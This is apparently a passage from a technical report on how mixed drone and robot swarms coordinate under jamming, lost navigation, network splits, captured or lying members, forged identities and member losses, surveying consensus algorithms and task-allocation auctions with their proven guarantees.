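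TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* describes a theoretical way around this limit, a 2007 result by Özgür, Lévêque and Tse in which groups of radios transmit together as if they were one large antenna. The network's total capacity can then grow in proportion to its size. But the radios must already cooperate closely, so the method is unpromising for a swarm that is losing its links.

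A swarm can also save bandwidth by transmitting only when something important happens. Joshi and colleagues recommend such event-triggered protocols for mixed swarms with little bandwidth. But a member that hears nothing then can't tell whether its neighbour has no news or a jammer is blocking the signal. Regular "still here" messages would let it tell the difference but use up some of the bandwidth saved. Protection against false messages also adds to the load because it requires more links, as Lee and Panagou (2024) explain in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*.

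### Losing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation gives each member its position and velocity and the accurate time. An attacker can jam satellite navigation signals, the links between members, or both.

Without satellite navigation, the robots in a swarm can still hold a formation by measuring their positions relative to one another. They can't detect from these measurements whether the whole formation is moving, so wind could carry the swarm over a border while the spacing between robots stays correct.

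The formation also holds its shape less well. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) analysed $M$ identical vehicles, each subject to its own random pushes and reacting only to nearby vehicles. It calculated how far vehicles stray from their proper places relative to the rest of the formation. The entries below show how the variance (the average squared error) grows with $M$.

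| What each vehicle can measure | Line | Flat grid | Three-dimensional grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own absolute position and velocity | Stays bounded | Stays bounded | Stays bounded |
| One of the two absolutely, the other relative to neighbours | $M$ | $\log M$ | Stays bounded |
| Both only relative to neighbours | $M^3$ | $M$ | $M^{1/3}$ |

Suppose a formation with only relative measurements grows from 10 vehicles to 100. In a line, the variance grows a thousandfold, so the typical error becomes about 32 times larger. In a three-dimensional grid, the typical error grows by only about half, because each vehicle has neighbours on many sides to steady it. Bamieh and colleagues compare the motion of a long line to an accordion, because the line slowly stretches and squeezes in a way that is hard to notice from any one vehicle.

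Better tuning won't remove the problem. They proved that, for a broad class of linear rules using only nearby vehicles, performance can't scale any better than this unless the vehicles are allowed ever stronger corrections. Air resistance helps because it works like a measurement of absolute velocity, which moves a formation up one row in the table. But that velocity is relative to the air, so it doesn't protect against a steady wind. The proof assumes identical vehicles, so it doesn't directly cover a mixed swarm.

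Consensus can reduce some position errors. If 25 drones have independent position errors of about 50 metres, averaging their estimates of the swarm's position cuts the typical error to about 10 metres. But averaging does not remove an error that all the drones share. If the same inaccurate map places every drone 30 metres too far east, the average will also be 30 metres too far east, however closely the drones agree.

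The group needs some reference to the outside world, perhaps from a member that recognises a landmark. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that if one member holds a fixed heading, as it might with a good compass, and the others are linked to it often enough, directly or through neighbours, they all converge to that heading.

### Staying within range

Swarm members can restrict their movements to avoid losing links. Suppose two drones have a radio range of one kilometre. If both stay inside a circle one kilometre across, centred on the midpoint between them, their next move can't leave them more than a kilometre apart, wherever each was trying to go. A drone with several neighbours uses one circle for each link it wants to keep and moves only within the area where they all overlap.

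Keeping every existing link guarantees that the swarm stays connected, but it restricts movement. Ten drones with a one-kilometre range can never stretch over more than nine kilometres, even if what they are looking for is twelve kilometres away. A drone with many neighbours may hardly be able to move at all. It could drop the links the swarm doesn't need, but identifying them requires information about distant parts of the graph. Members can instead estimate $\lambda_2$ together and avoid moves that would bring it too close to zero. The estimate takes messages and time, which are both scarce under jamming.

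The circles also only keep the drones within a set distance of each other, which doesn't guarantee that their radios work at that distance. If jamming cuts the usable range from a kilometre to 400 metres, every link longer than that fails at once, even though each drone has obeyed the rule. Flying closer together from the start leaves a margin, but a flat formation that halves its spacing covers only a quarter of the ground.

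Relays can also keep a spread-out swarm connected. A high-flying aircraft has a clear line of sight over hills and buildings, so it can link drones that can't reach one another directly. Under the consensus rule, a relay and 99 drones that communicate only with it need about 460 ticks to cut their disagreement to 1 per cent of its initial level, compared with 14,000 for a chain of 100. They could agree in two ticks if the relay collected all the values and sent back the average, but that would be central control, which fails if the relay is lost.

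This swarm is vulnerable because every route passes through one relay aircraft. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) uses this kind of case to distinguish faults from attacks. A random fault has a one in a hundred chance of hitting the relay, whereas an attacker who understands the network will target it every time. The relevant measure is therefore the number of aircraft an enemy must remove to split the network, which is one for this swarm and two if a second relay also reaches everyone.

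If a heterogeneous swarm loses its relay, the remaining robots may also lack the altitude or the transmitter to replace it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the relay idea with a MATLAB simulation in which three quadcopters survey a built-up area while a fixed-wing aircraft above manages their communications. A harder test would be to remove the fixed-wing aircraft and measure how much of the survey the quadcopters complete.

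### Coordinating without radio

In emergent coordination, members only watch one another, so there is no radio link to jam. But unless they can determine their own positions some other way, they have only relative measurements, which brings back the accordion-like stretching and compressing of the formation.

A bigger loss is the information that drones can't get by watching each other. A drone can see another turn left, but not which squares the other has searched, its battery level or how it has classified a vehicle under the trees. It may not even be able to tell which drone is the leader.

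The alternative is to plan everything before launch. If each of eight drones is assigned an eighth of the search area and a return time, they need no messages, but they also can't adapt. If one crashes, its sector goes unsearched because the others can't detect the loss. Such a group is hardly a swarm by the rough test of whether the others adjust when one robot is removed.

### When the swarm splits in two

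Once a swarm is partitioned, some orders cannot be guaranteed, however well each part is engineered. Suppose a swarm has orders to drop exactly one life raft to a crew in the water, and drones on both sides of the split carry rafts. If the western drones hear nothing from the eastern ones, the eastern drones may all have crashed, or they may be fine and a jammer is blocking their messages. The western drones cannot distinguish between these two situations, so they must do the same thing in both.

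If the western drones would drop a raft when the eastern drones have crashed, they will also drop one when the eastern drones are fine, because without a link they can't tell the difference. The same is true of the eastern drones, so the crew may get two rafts. To rule out two rafts, at least one group must hold back when it loses contact, but it will then also hold back when the other group has crashed and the crew needs its raft. Computer scientists call the general result the CAP theorem. When a network splits into parts that can't communicate, a system can't guarantee both that every part keeps responding and that all parts stay consistent.

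Designers can choose what to give up, and one option is a majority rule, under which only a group with more than half the original drones may make decisions that bind the whole swarm. If 30 drones split into groups of 18 and 12, the 18 can keep making these decisions while the 12 wait. Two groups can't both have a majority, so they can't make conflicting decisions. But if the swarm splits into three groups of 10, none of them can make these decisions. The same happens if 16 drones are lost, because the 14 survivors can't tell that they are the only ones left.

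Another option is to assign responsibilities in advance, with the western drones dropping rafts only in the west. Both parts can then keep working, but if one part is destroyed, its work goes undone. Or the swarm can accept contradictions and sort them out later. This suits a search map well, because when the parts meet again they can combine their lists of searched squares. It doesn't suit actions that nobody can undo. Dropping a second raft does no harm, but if both parts strike the same target, the later strike may hit people who have come to help the wounded.

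Even the simple averaging rule gives different results depending on why contact was lost. In the earlier example, the drones start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees and hold 10, 40 and 70 after one tick. If jamming then cuts off C for a while, A and B settle on 25 and C stays at 70. When the link returns, all three converge to 40, the correct average, because their headings still add up to 120. But if C has crashed, A and B stay at 25. This is neither the average of all three initial headings nor the average of A and B's own, which is 15, because C had already shifted B's heading before it crashed. Neither drone can tell from the headings alone that anything is wrong.

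### Evidence from recent trials

Field trials in 2025 and 2026 have produced few numbers to compare with these results. In June 2026 the coordination firm Tashi Network and the Indian drone company DroneVerse announced tests in the Delhi region that ran over 72 hours, according to Business Standard. The drones communicated directly with one another rather than through a control station. In one scenario they searched for targets and requested a human operator's approval before going further. In a search and rescue scenario, one drone returned with a low battery and the others divided up its share of the area.

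Tashi's chief executive said the trial proved that the swarm could keep working under jamming that makes other systems fail. The published details don't support so strong a claim. They don't give the number of drones, describe any jamming or report a failure rate. A drone with a low battery can also announce that it is leaving, which a jammed drone can't do. And the test area covered 20,000 square metres, equal to a square about 140 metres across, so every drone could probably receive signals from every other most of the time, which is close to the easiest possible communication graph.

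Lockheed Martin's T-REX trial leaves similar questions open. Organizers of such trials could answer many of them by logging which messages arrived and when. From the log, outsiders could work out the longest period over which the working links, taken together, failed to connect the whole swarm. They could then compare that period with the time the mission allowed, and check whether the theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues applied to the flight.

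## What if some members are faulty, captured or deceived?

A swarm can tolerate a few members that send false values, as long as each properly working member receives values from many others and the designers have not underestimated how many members will send false ones. The proofs limit how far the false values can shift the value the group agrees on, but don't show that the agreed value is true. If the same deception misleads every sensor, the swarm will agree on a false value even when every member reports its readings accurately.

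### How one member can steer the rest

Linear consensus, the averaging rule that brings a swarm to a common number, fails as soon as one member stops updating its value in response to its neighbours. In the earlier example, drones A, B and C start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees and use a step size of one third. If C keeps sending 90 whatever it receives, A and B hold 10 and 40 after one tick and 20 and about 47 after two. They keep turning until both reach 90.

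The same thing happens whatever value C sends. At every tick, a drone's gap from C's value becomes a weighted average of its own previous gap and its neighbours' gaps. C's gap is always zero, which lowers the average for B, and B's smaller gap then lowers A's, so all the gaps shrink toward zero. If C reported an altitude of 5,000 metres, the others would climb toward it.

*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that designers sometimes use this property deliberately, so that a leader with special information can guide a formation. A drone with a stuck sensor, or one the enemy has captured, has just as much influence as such a leader.

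### Exact agreement when some members lie

A *Byzantine member* is one that may send false and inconsistent messages because it is faulty or has been captured. Much of the difficulty comes from the inconsistency. For example, suppose three drones, A, B and C, must all go on or all turn back. B tells A to go on, but C tells A that B said to turn back. Either B sent different messages to A and C, or C is misreporting B. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell whether B or C is the Byzantine member. A fourth drone would give A another report of what B said, and A could then follow the majority.

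Yuan and Ishii (2022) state in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that a swarm with up to $f$ Byzantine members can reach exact agreement if and only if it has at least $3f+1$ members and its communication graph has a connectivity of at least $2f+1$. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the graph. If only $2f$ members connect two halves of a swarm, $f$ Byzantine members among them can alter every message they relay while the other $f$ relay it correctly, and the receiver cannot tell which version is true.

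Tolerating ten liars therefore takes at least 31 members and a connectivity of at least 21. A chain has a connectivity of one, so it can't tolerate even one liar. Neither can a swarm whose members all communicate through one relay aircraft.

These limits assume that messages arrive on time and that members can't prove who wrote what. If each drone signs its messages with a key that nobody else has, C can't forge an order from B, and honest members no longer need to outnumber liars by more than two to one.

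### Agreement without a deadline

Without the timing assumption, even an honest swarm may never reach a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, 1985) considered computers that must all choose the same value, 0 or 1. No computer lies, and the network delivers every message, but a message may take arbitrarily long and one computer may stop without warning. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision under these conditions unless it makes some choices at random.

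The proof starts from the computers' initial votes. If everyone votes 0 the outcome is 0, and if everyone votes 1 it is 1. If the votes alone settled the outcome, changing them from 0 to 1 one at a time would reach a point where a single computer's vote switched it. But that computer might stop before sending anything. The others would then receive the same messages whichever way it voted, so they would have to make the same decision. So for at least one of these two sets of votes, the outcome also depends on timing. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any such undecided state, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided state, so unlucky delays can postpone the decision forever.

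As in a partition, the difficulty is that other members cannot tell whether a silent member has crashed or is only slow. Fischer and colleagues noted that the problem can still be solved in practice, either with realistic limits on delay or with a procedure that reaches a decision with probability 1. Many computer systems are designed never to make contradictory decisions, but they guarantee a decision only while messages arrive promptly. A swarm designed this way would still avoid contradictory decisions under jamming, but it might not reach any decision.

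### Discarding the extremes

Many tasks don't need exact agreement. Headings that differ by a tenth of a degree are close enough, and for values like these there is a simple defence called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designers first choose $F$, the number of liars to allow for. Wehbe and Williams (2022), in *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning*, describe what each member then does at every tick:

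1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the $F$ largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a member has the value 10, receives 9, 11, 12 and 100 from others, and allows for one unreliable sender. It discards the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 9, then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. A plain average of all five values would be 28.4. The member never identifies the unreliable sender, and as a precaution it also discards the 9, which came from a reliable one.

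A cleverer liar could send 11.5 instead of 100. The member would then discard the honest 12 along with the 9, keep the false 11.5 and end up at about 10.8. This does little harm, because the false value lies between honest ones. In general, if a member keeps a liar's value that is higher than its own, it must have discarded $F$ values at least as high. At most $F-1$ of those came from other liars, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The same argument works for low values. Liars can therefore never push an honest member outside the range of values that honest members started with.

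All this depends on choosing $F$ correctly. In one simulation by Saulnier and colleagues, two of 100 robots lied while the others allowed for only one liar. When each robot heard only its immediate neighbours, the group still reached a value within the honest range, probably because no honest robot heard both liars. Hearing their neighbours' neighbours as well would have helped the robots with the right $F$, but with $F$ too low it led the group to converge on the value of one of the liars.

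Setting $F$ too high causes a different failure, in which members discard so much of the information they receive that they stop influencing one another. A commander can rarely know how many drones an enemy has captured. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) is part of a line of research that tries to avoid fixing $F$ in advance.

### How well connected the swarm must be

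W-MSR can also fail when nobody lies. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example with 100 members in two groups of 50. Each member hears the other 49 in its own group and exactly one member of the other group. An enemy would have to remove 50 members to split this network. But if one group holds the value 0 and the other holds 100, each member hears only one value that differs from its own and discards it as a possible lie, so the two groups never agree.

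A property called *r-robustness* prevents this deadlock. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. The example is only 1-robust. Zhang and colleagues cite the main theorem, which is that W-MSR brings the honest members to a common value within their starting range if the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest member has more than $F$ liars among its neighbours. The threshold is $2F+1$ because a member discards at most $2F$ values, so a member with $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group always keeps at least one of their values.

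Allowing for ten liars therefore takes a 21-robust graph, in which every member must hear at least 21 others. A graph's robustness cannot exceed half its number of members, rounded up, so the swarm needs at least 41 members. Lee and Panagou proved in 2024 that any $r$-robust graph has at least $3r(r-1)/2$ links, which comes to 630 here. If all 41 members could hear one another there would be 820 links, so a 21-robust design can omit less than a quarter of them.

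A different condition applies if the whole swarm contains at most $F$ liars and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, as an ordinary radio broadcast would force it to. For any two separate groups, either every member of one group must have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it, or at least $F+1$ members of the two groups combined must have that many neighbours outside their own group. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) includes a proof that W-MSR can't work on any fixed graph that doesn't meet this condition. The condition is no longer sufficient if a captured drone can send different values to different neighbours.

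### Checking robustness and keeping it

It is hard to find out how robust a given graph is, because the definition covers every pair of groups. Ten members can form 28,501 such pairs, and 41 members about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Anyone can quickly confirm that a particular pair fails the test. But Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graph passes is coNP-complete for any $r$ of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for every graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A moving swarm would have to repeat the check whenever its links changed.

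Bad cases may be rare, because Zhang and colleagues also showed that large graphs with random links become robust at practically the same density of links at which they become connected. But radio links don't form at random. Two clusters of drones on either side of a ridge, with a few links across it, resemble the example that deadlocks.

Designers can avoid checking a graph's robustness by using one already proved robust. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) shows how to build graphs of any size that are as robust as possible with the fewest possible links. Saulnier and colleagues proved that if each robot is linked to those in the adjoining patches of ground, the graph tolerates one robot that sends false information, and that adding links to neighbours' neighbours raises this to two. These results are useful for planning a formation, but they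 don't guarantee that the links will keep working once the drones are in the air.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) covers robots that move. It replaces the check with a count that each robot can make of its own neighbours. In a swarm of $n$ robots, at most $F$ of which send false values, W-MSR works if each of the others always has at least $F + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding down. This assumes that a robot sending false values broadcasts the same value to all its neighbours. The paper's controller adjusts each robot's movements to keep enough neighbours in range.

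The simpler test requires more links. In a swarm of 100 members with up to ten liars, each honest member needs 60 neighbours at all times. In the simulation, 11 robots, two of them liars, tried to leave in four directions. The honest robots stopped spreading out when going further would have left them with fewer than seven neighbours. They reached agreement but did not reach their destinations. Jamming would make this worse by cutting links that the swarm needs to tolerate liars.

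### Agreeing on a falsehood

Yuan and Ishii define the "safety" of an agreed value as staying within a range set by the honest members' initial values. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. If honest estimates of a boat's position run from 2 to 10 kilometres east of the launch point and average 4, a swarm that settles on 10 still satisfies the definition.

Agreeing on a position raises a further problem because a position has at least two coordinates. Suppose the honest drones propose meeting points along a straight road, at 0, 5 and 10 kilometres both east and north. If they filter the two coordinates separately, the guarantee is only that each coordinate stays between 0 and 10, so they could agree to meet at 0 east and 10 north, about 7 kilometres from the road. Geometric methods can keep the agreed point between the honest proposals, though *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient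 Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* describes the problem as substantially more challenging than agreeing on a single number.

Deception that reaches every honest member is worse, because W-MSR can then discard correct reports. For example, a false satellite signal might make nearly all the drones place the swarm about 500 metres east of its true position. One drone recognises a bridge and reports the correct figure, 0. A neighbour set to tolerate one faulty member has a value of 500 and receives 498, 501, 503 and 0. It discards 503 and the correct value, 0, then averages the rest to just under 500. The drones' close agreement would also reassure an operator, and any records kept for a later inquiry would contain the same false position.

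The error can also spread from one drone to another. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes research on how attacks on robots' perception spread when the robots locate themselves relative to one another, and then corrupt the team's planning.

When only one member has a piece of information, there is no range of honest values to compare it with. Wehbe and Williams note that a team exploring efficiently sends each robot to a different place, so there is no straightforward way to tell a good measurement from a corrupted one. They have the robots run W-MSR on a few numbers that describe how the environment varies overall, which every robot can estimate from its own data. This protects the estimate of overall variation, but it doesn't show whether a single drone's report of an empty building was correct.

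### Forged identities

So far, each drone that sends false information has been counted as one member. In a *Sybil attack*, one machine poses as several members, so a limit on the number of captured drones no longer limits the number of false identities in the swarm.

In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of eight drones exploring buildings, tunnels and forests. With no defence, one compromised drone posing as eight extra teammates left an average of 25 per cent of the space unexplored, and 45 per cent in offices. The invented teammates claimed areas and sent false scans, so the real drones stayed away and the mission ended early, even though nothing had crashed and no messages had gone missing.

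Filtering messages by content fails when most of the apparent senders are fake, but the radio signal itself may reveal them. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), five honest ground robots agreed on a heading while three hostile robots posed as nine. Each honest robot repeatedly checked every sender's signal for signs of forgery and scored its trustworthiness. A single score is unreliable, so the robot accepted a sender only when it was statistically confident that the sender's average score was above one half. The calculation allows for repeated checking, which would otherwise raise the chance of an eventual mistake.

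In 35 trials, the robots never accepted a forged sender, and they needed about 40 scores per link to classify every sender correctly. An earlier method, which trusts senders at first and drops them later, accepted about 70 false messages per trial. With that method, the final heading fell outside the honest robots' range in every trial.

The guarantee in this work is probabilistic and requires a detector that does better than chance. That is a modest requirement for detecting forged identities, but it may be much harder to meet for a captured drone that uses its own radio and identity, because its signal may be normal.

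### When an enemy knows the rules

Pirani and colleagues emphasise that an attacker can study a swarm's algorithms before acting. W-MSR's guarantee covers any values that lying members might send, so knowing how the algorithm works does not help an attacker break that guarantee.

But the guarantee covers only the agreed value, and a swarm follows many other rules that an opponent can exploit. If members always move away from approaching objects, an opponent can influence where they go without capturing any of them. If they turn back when their links weaken, jamming may be enough to send them home. In the simulation of resilience-aware motion, the honest robots packed closer together when the two liars understated how well connected they were, and the formation spread out when the liars overstated it. The honest robots still reached agreement both times, as guaranteed. The proof also assumes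 that liars move by the same rules as the rest of the swarm and don't ram other robots.

Pirani and colleagues list randomisation among the ways to prevent attacks. Random responses make a swarm harder for an enemy to exploit, but they also mean its commander can predict its behaviour less reliably.

### Whether better defences answer the problem

A sensible designer would combine W-MSR with other defences, each of which helps against different attacks. Signed messages let robots reject outsiders, detection finds impostors that get in, and a mix of sensors makes it difficult to deceive all the robots at once.

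Signatures work well against outsiders and invented names. Mahesh and colleagues point out that signatures require keys and a trusted authority before the mission, and that they don't stop a compromised drone from lying under its own valid name. Signatures also don't help when an honest drone signs a false reading.

Other members can detect some of those lies if they can look for themselves. In one defence simulated by Mahesh and colleagues, each drone ignored an identity until it had seen the matching body, or until two teammates whose bodies it had seen vouched for that identity. Exploration recovered fully, and without an attacker the defence raised the time to cover 90 per cent of a map only from 134 to 155 seconds. Across all 2,350 missions, teammates wrongly expelled an honest drone only twice. But two colluding attackers still left about 1,400 false cells in a typical honest drone's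 map, compared with about 60 normally. The tests were also easier than they might have been, because the compromised drone always told the truth under its real name. And drones can check a map afterwards because walls don't move, but a report that calls for immediate action may leave no time to check it.

Varied sensors are the best defence against a deception that fools many drones at once, but only if the swarm gives each type of sensor one vote. Suppose 30 drones navigate by satellite, five match camera images to a map, and five track their own movements from the launch point. A false satellite signal shifts the position estimates of the first 30 by 500 metres. If each drone has one vote, the false position wins by 30 to 10. If each type of sensor has one vote, and the three estimates are off by 500, 0 and 40 metres, the middle value is off by 40 metres, which is tolerable.

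Counting this way replaces the assumption that few drones lie with the assumption that at most one type of sensor is wrong at a time. That assumption could fail if fog blinds the cameras during a satellite attack. The small groups are also easier to capture, since an enemy who controls three of the five camera drones controls that group's vote. Yuan and Ishii mention research that also assumes attackers can compromise only one type of member. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends assuming by default that some robots in a fleet are Byzantine, and lists quorums based on independent sensing among the defences that still need research.

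## Can different machines divide the work among themselves with any assurance of quality?

Different machines can divide up work with a modest guarantee of quality. If each task needs only one machine, extra tasks bring diminishing returns, and messages get through, then a simple auction among the machines achieves at least half the best possible score. The guarantee weakens if the swarm has to plan for losing machines, and it can disappear if tasks need several machines with different skills.

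### Why the best division is hard to find

Joshi and colleagues write task allocation as a cost problem. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of member $i$ doing task $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. The swarm then has to find

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for every task } j,$$

with $a_{ij} = 0$ whenever member $i$ lacks the capability for task $j$.

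In this form the problem is easy, because each task can go to whichever member does it most efficiently. It stays manageable even if each member can take only one task. A hundred drones can be paired with a hundred search areas in about $10^{158}$ ways, but a standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the most efficient pairing in roughly a million steps, so a huge number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard.

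The difficulty comes from tasks that affect one another. Searching an island costs a drone much less if it is already flying to the next island, so the swarm needs a score for each member's whole set of tasks:

$$\max \sum_i s_i(T_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of tasks that member $i$ takes, no task belongs to two sets, and $s_i$ is the score member $i$ earns for the whole set. Four drones can split ten search points into ordered routes in about a billion ways, and fifty points in about $7 \times 10^{68}$. No known method always finds the best routes quickly. *Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning* (Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem in which each robot picks one of several paths and the robots' views may overlap. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for it would also provide fast methods for thousands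 of other problems, which computer scientists have sought for decades without success.

### Planning when members see different things

The problem becomes even harder when robots share a goal but each has to act on its own observations. Before the mission, a planner has to decide what each robot will do after every sequence of observations it might make. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete, even for two robots.

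NEXP is a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, so even writing one down and checking it can take exponential time. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-hard problems, this is strongly suspected but not proven. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

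The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of observations. Suppose a robot takes ten looks at its surroundings, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions after each look. A plan must specify an action for each of 2,046 possible sequences of results, so there are about $10^{616}$ plans for that robot alone. A robot working alone can avoid comparing them all by summarising its observations as a set of probabilities about the world and planning from those. With two robots this summary is not enough, because the right action for one also depends on what the other has observed and will therefore do.

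The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a mission. Each of two robots receives the coordinates of one square on a large board, without learning the other robot's square, and must name a tile for it. The robots avoid a penalty only if their tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. They can be certain of avoiding it only if they agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board beforehand. Forty coin flips are enough to choose two squares on a board of more than a million squares, so a short mission can contain a very large puzzle.

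This is a worst-case result, and many real missions are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies useful classes of problems that can be solved exactly in polynomial time. It also shows that communication between robots does not change the worst-case complexity of any class studied. Robots that could share every observation instantly and without using any resources would in effect be a single planner, but real swarms must also decide which messages are worth sending.

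### How an auction divides the work

Because the best plan is usually out of reach, designers look for quick methods that are provably not too far from it. The best known is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) set out in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Each member keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard for each task and who made it. Members then repeat two phases:

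1. **Bidding.** A member adds tasks to its bundle one at a time. Its bid for a task is the amount by which the task would raise its own score, given the tasks already in its bundle. It considers only tasks for which its bid beats the highest on its list, and adds the one with the largest gain.
2. **Comparing lists.** Members send their lists to their neighbours and keep the higher bid for each task, with a fixed rule for ties. A member that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards.

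Suppose drones A and B can each take up to two of three search areas, X, Y and Z. A bids 10 for X and then 6 for Y, while B bids 12 for X and then 5 for Z. When A receives B's list, it drops X. It also drops Y, because its bid of 6 assumed it would search X too. In the next round, A bids 7 for Y alone. Adding Z would gain A only 3, less than B's bid of 5, so A searches Y and B searches X and Z, for a total of 24.

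The auction is certain to settle if returns diminish, meaning a task never becomes more valuable to a member because of others it has taken. The highest opening bid then wins its task, because no later bid for that task can exceed it. Once every member has received that bid, the task is settled, and the same argument applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks. If the communication graph is fixed and no messages are lost, each task takes at most as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant members. Ten drones in a chain therefore settle 20 tasks within 180 rounds.

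Members have to agree only on the winning bids, so their maps can differ. If A's map shows area Y farther away than it is, A will bid too little and the swarm may give Y to a worse-placed drone, but only one drone will go. Choi and colleagues showed that the assignments stay free of conflicts despite such differences.

### Why the auction gets at least half

*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) explains that the auction produces the same result as a "greedy" central planner, which always makes the assignment with the largest immediate gain. Under diminishing returns, this guarantees at least half the best achievable score.

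The auction can lose almost half of the best possible total score. Suppose drones A and B each have time for one mapping job. A can map the harbour for a score of 10.1 or the bridge for 10. B can't reach the bridge, but it can map the harbour for 10. A wins the harbour with the highest bid, which leaves B with nothing to do. The total is 10.1, whereas sending A to the bridge and B to the harbour would have scored 20.

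When each member takes one task, the auction's plan is worth at least half as much as the best plan. Each assignment the auction makes rules out at most two assignments in the best plan, the one that gives that member a different task and the one that gives that task to a different member. Neither can be worth more than the assignment the auction chose, or the auction would have chosen it instead, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the auction's. Mathematicians can extend this argument to bundles of tasks when the tasks have diminishing returns.

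*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* describes a later decentralised method with better guarantees. The method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible score if extra work never lowers the score, and at least 37 per cent if it can.

### Planning for lost members

A plan with a high score may depend heavily on one machine. Suppose a high-flying drone can photograph areas 1 to 6. One small drone can photograph either areas 1 to 3 or area 7, and another can photograph either areas 4 to 6 or area 8. If nothing fails, the best plan sends the small drones to areas 7 and 8, and the swarm covers all eight areas. But if the swarm loses the high-flying drone, it covers only two. If the small drones instead photograph areas 1 to 6 between them, the swarm covers six areas whichever drone it loses, but also only six when nothing fails.

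Zhou and colleagues treat the general problem as a game. The robots choose their actions, then an attacker who has seen their choices removes the $\beta$ robots whose loss does the most harm. The robots try to maximize the score after the attack. A common approach is to set aside the $\beta$ robots with the most valuable individual actions as "bait", then plan for the rest as if the bait were already gone. In the example, this gives the plan that always covers six areas.

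Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization*, list the guarantees for several versions of the problem. In the simplest, where a planner picks a fixed number of items from one list, the plan achieves at least this share of the best score that any plan could keep after its own worst loss:

$$\max\!\left(1-\kappa,\ \frac{1}{\beta+1}\right) \cdot \frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{\kappa}$$

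Curvature, $\kappa$, measures how much contributions can overlap. It is close to 0 when they hardly overlap and 1 when others can make some contribution redundant. With two losses, the guarantee is 39 per cent at a curvature of 0.5 and 21 per cent at a curvature of 1. With ten losses and a curvature of 1, it is about 6 per cent. At a curvature of 0, the method finds the best plan, according to *Resilient Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2017).

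The survivors may also lose contact with one another. Hwang and colleagues therefore require a communication graph that stays connected after any $\beta$ losses. Their method changes one robot's path at a time, and if no available path would preserve this property, the robot stays where it is. The usual proof for greedy methods doesn't apply under this requirement, because it relies on every part of an acceptable plan also being acceptable. For example, four robots linked in a square stay connected if any one fails. But if a planner removes one robot from the plan, the other three form a chain, which would split if the middle one failed.

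The new guarantee squares the first factor in the formula, using a slightly different measure of overlap, and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 to account for the need to keep the links. If both measures of overlap are 0.5 and this number is 0.8, the guarantee is about 16 per cent of the best score among plans that also preserve the links. The proof assumes that the swarm starts out well connected, that every radio has a fixed range and that the designers have set $\beta$ high enough. It allows links to break while the robots are moving, as long as they work at the end of each path.

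Zhou and colleagues made this kind of planning much faster by dividing robots into groups whose members can all communicate directly with one another. The groups plan at the same time. In simulations with up to 100 robots, planning took between 0.5 and 15 milliseconds, with almost no loss in the number of targets covered. In their model, a "lost" robot has a blocked sensor but can still relay messages, so a crash is worse than the losses they consider.

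Dividing the swarm also makes planning more cautious, because each group must plan for every attack being aimed at it. If 30 robots form six groups of five and the designers allow for five losses, every group plans for losing all its members. Each robot then takes its own best path without considering overlap with the others. In an improved version, robots reduce this problem by exchanging information with others up to three links away.

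### What lost and late messages do

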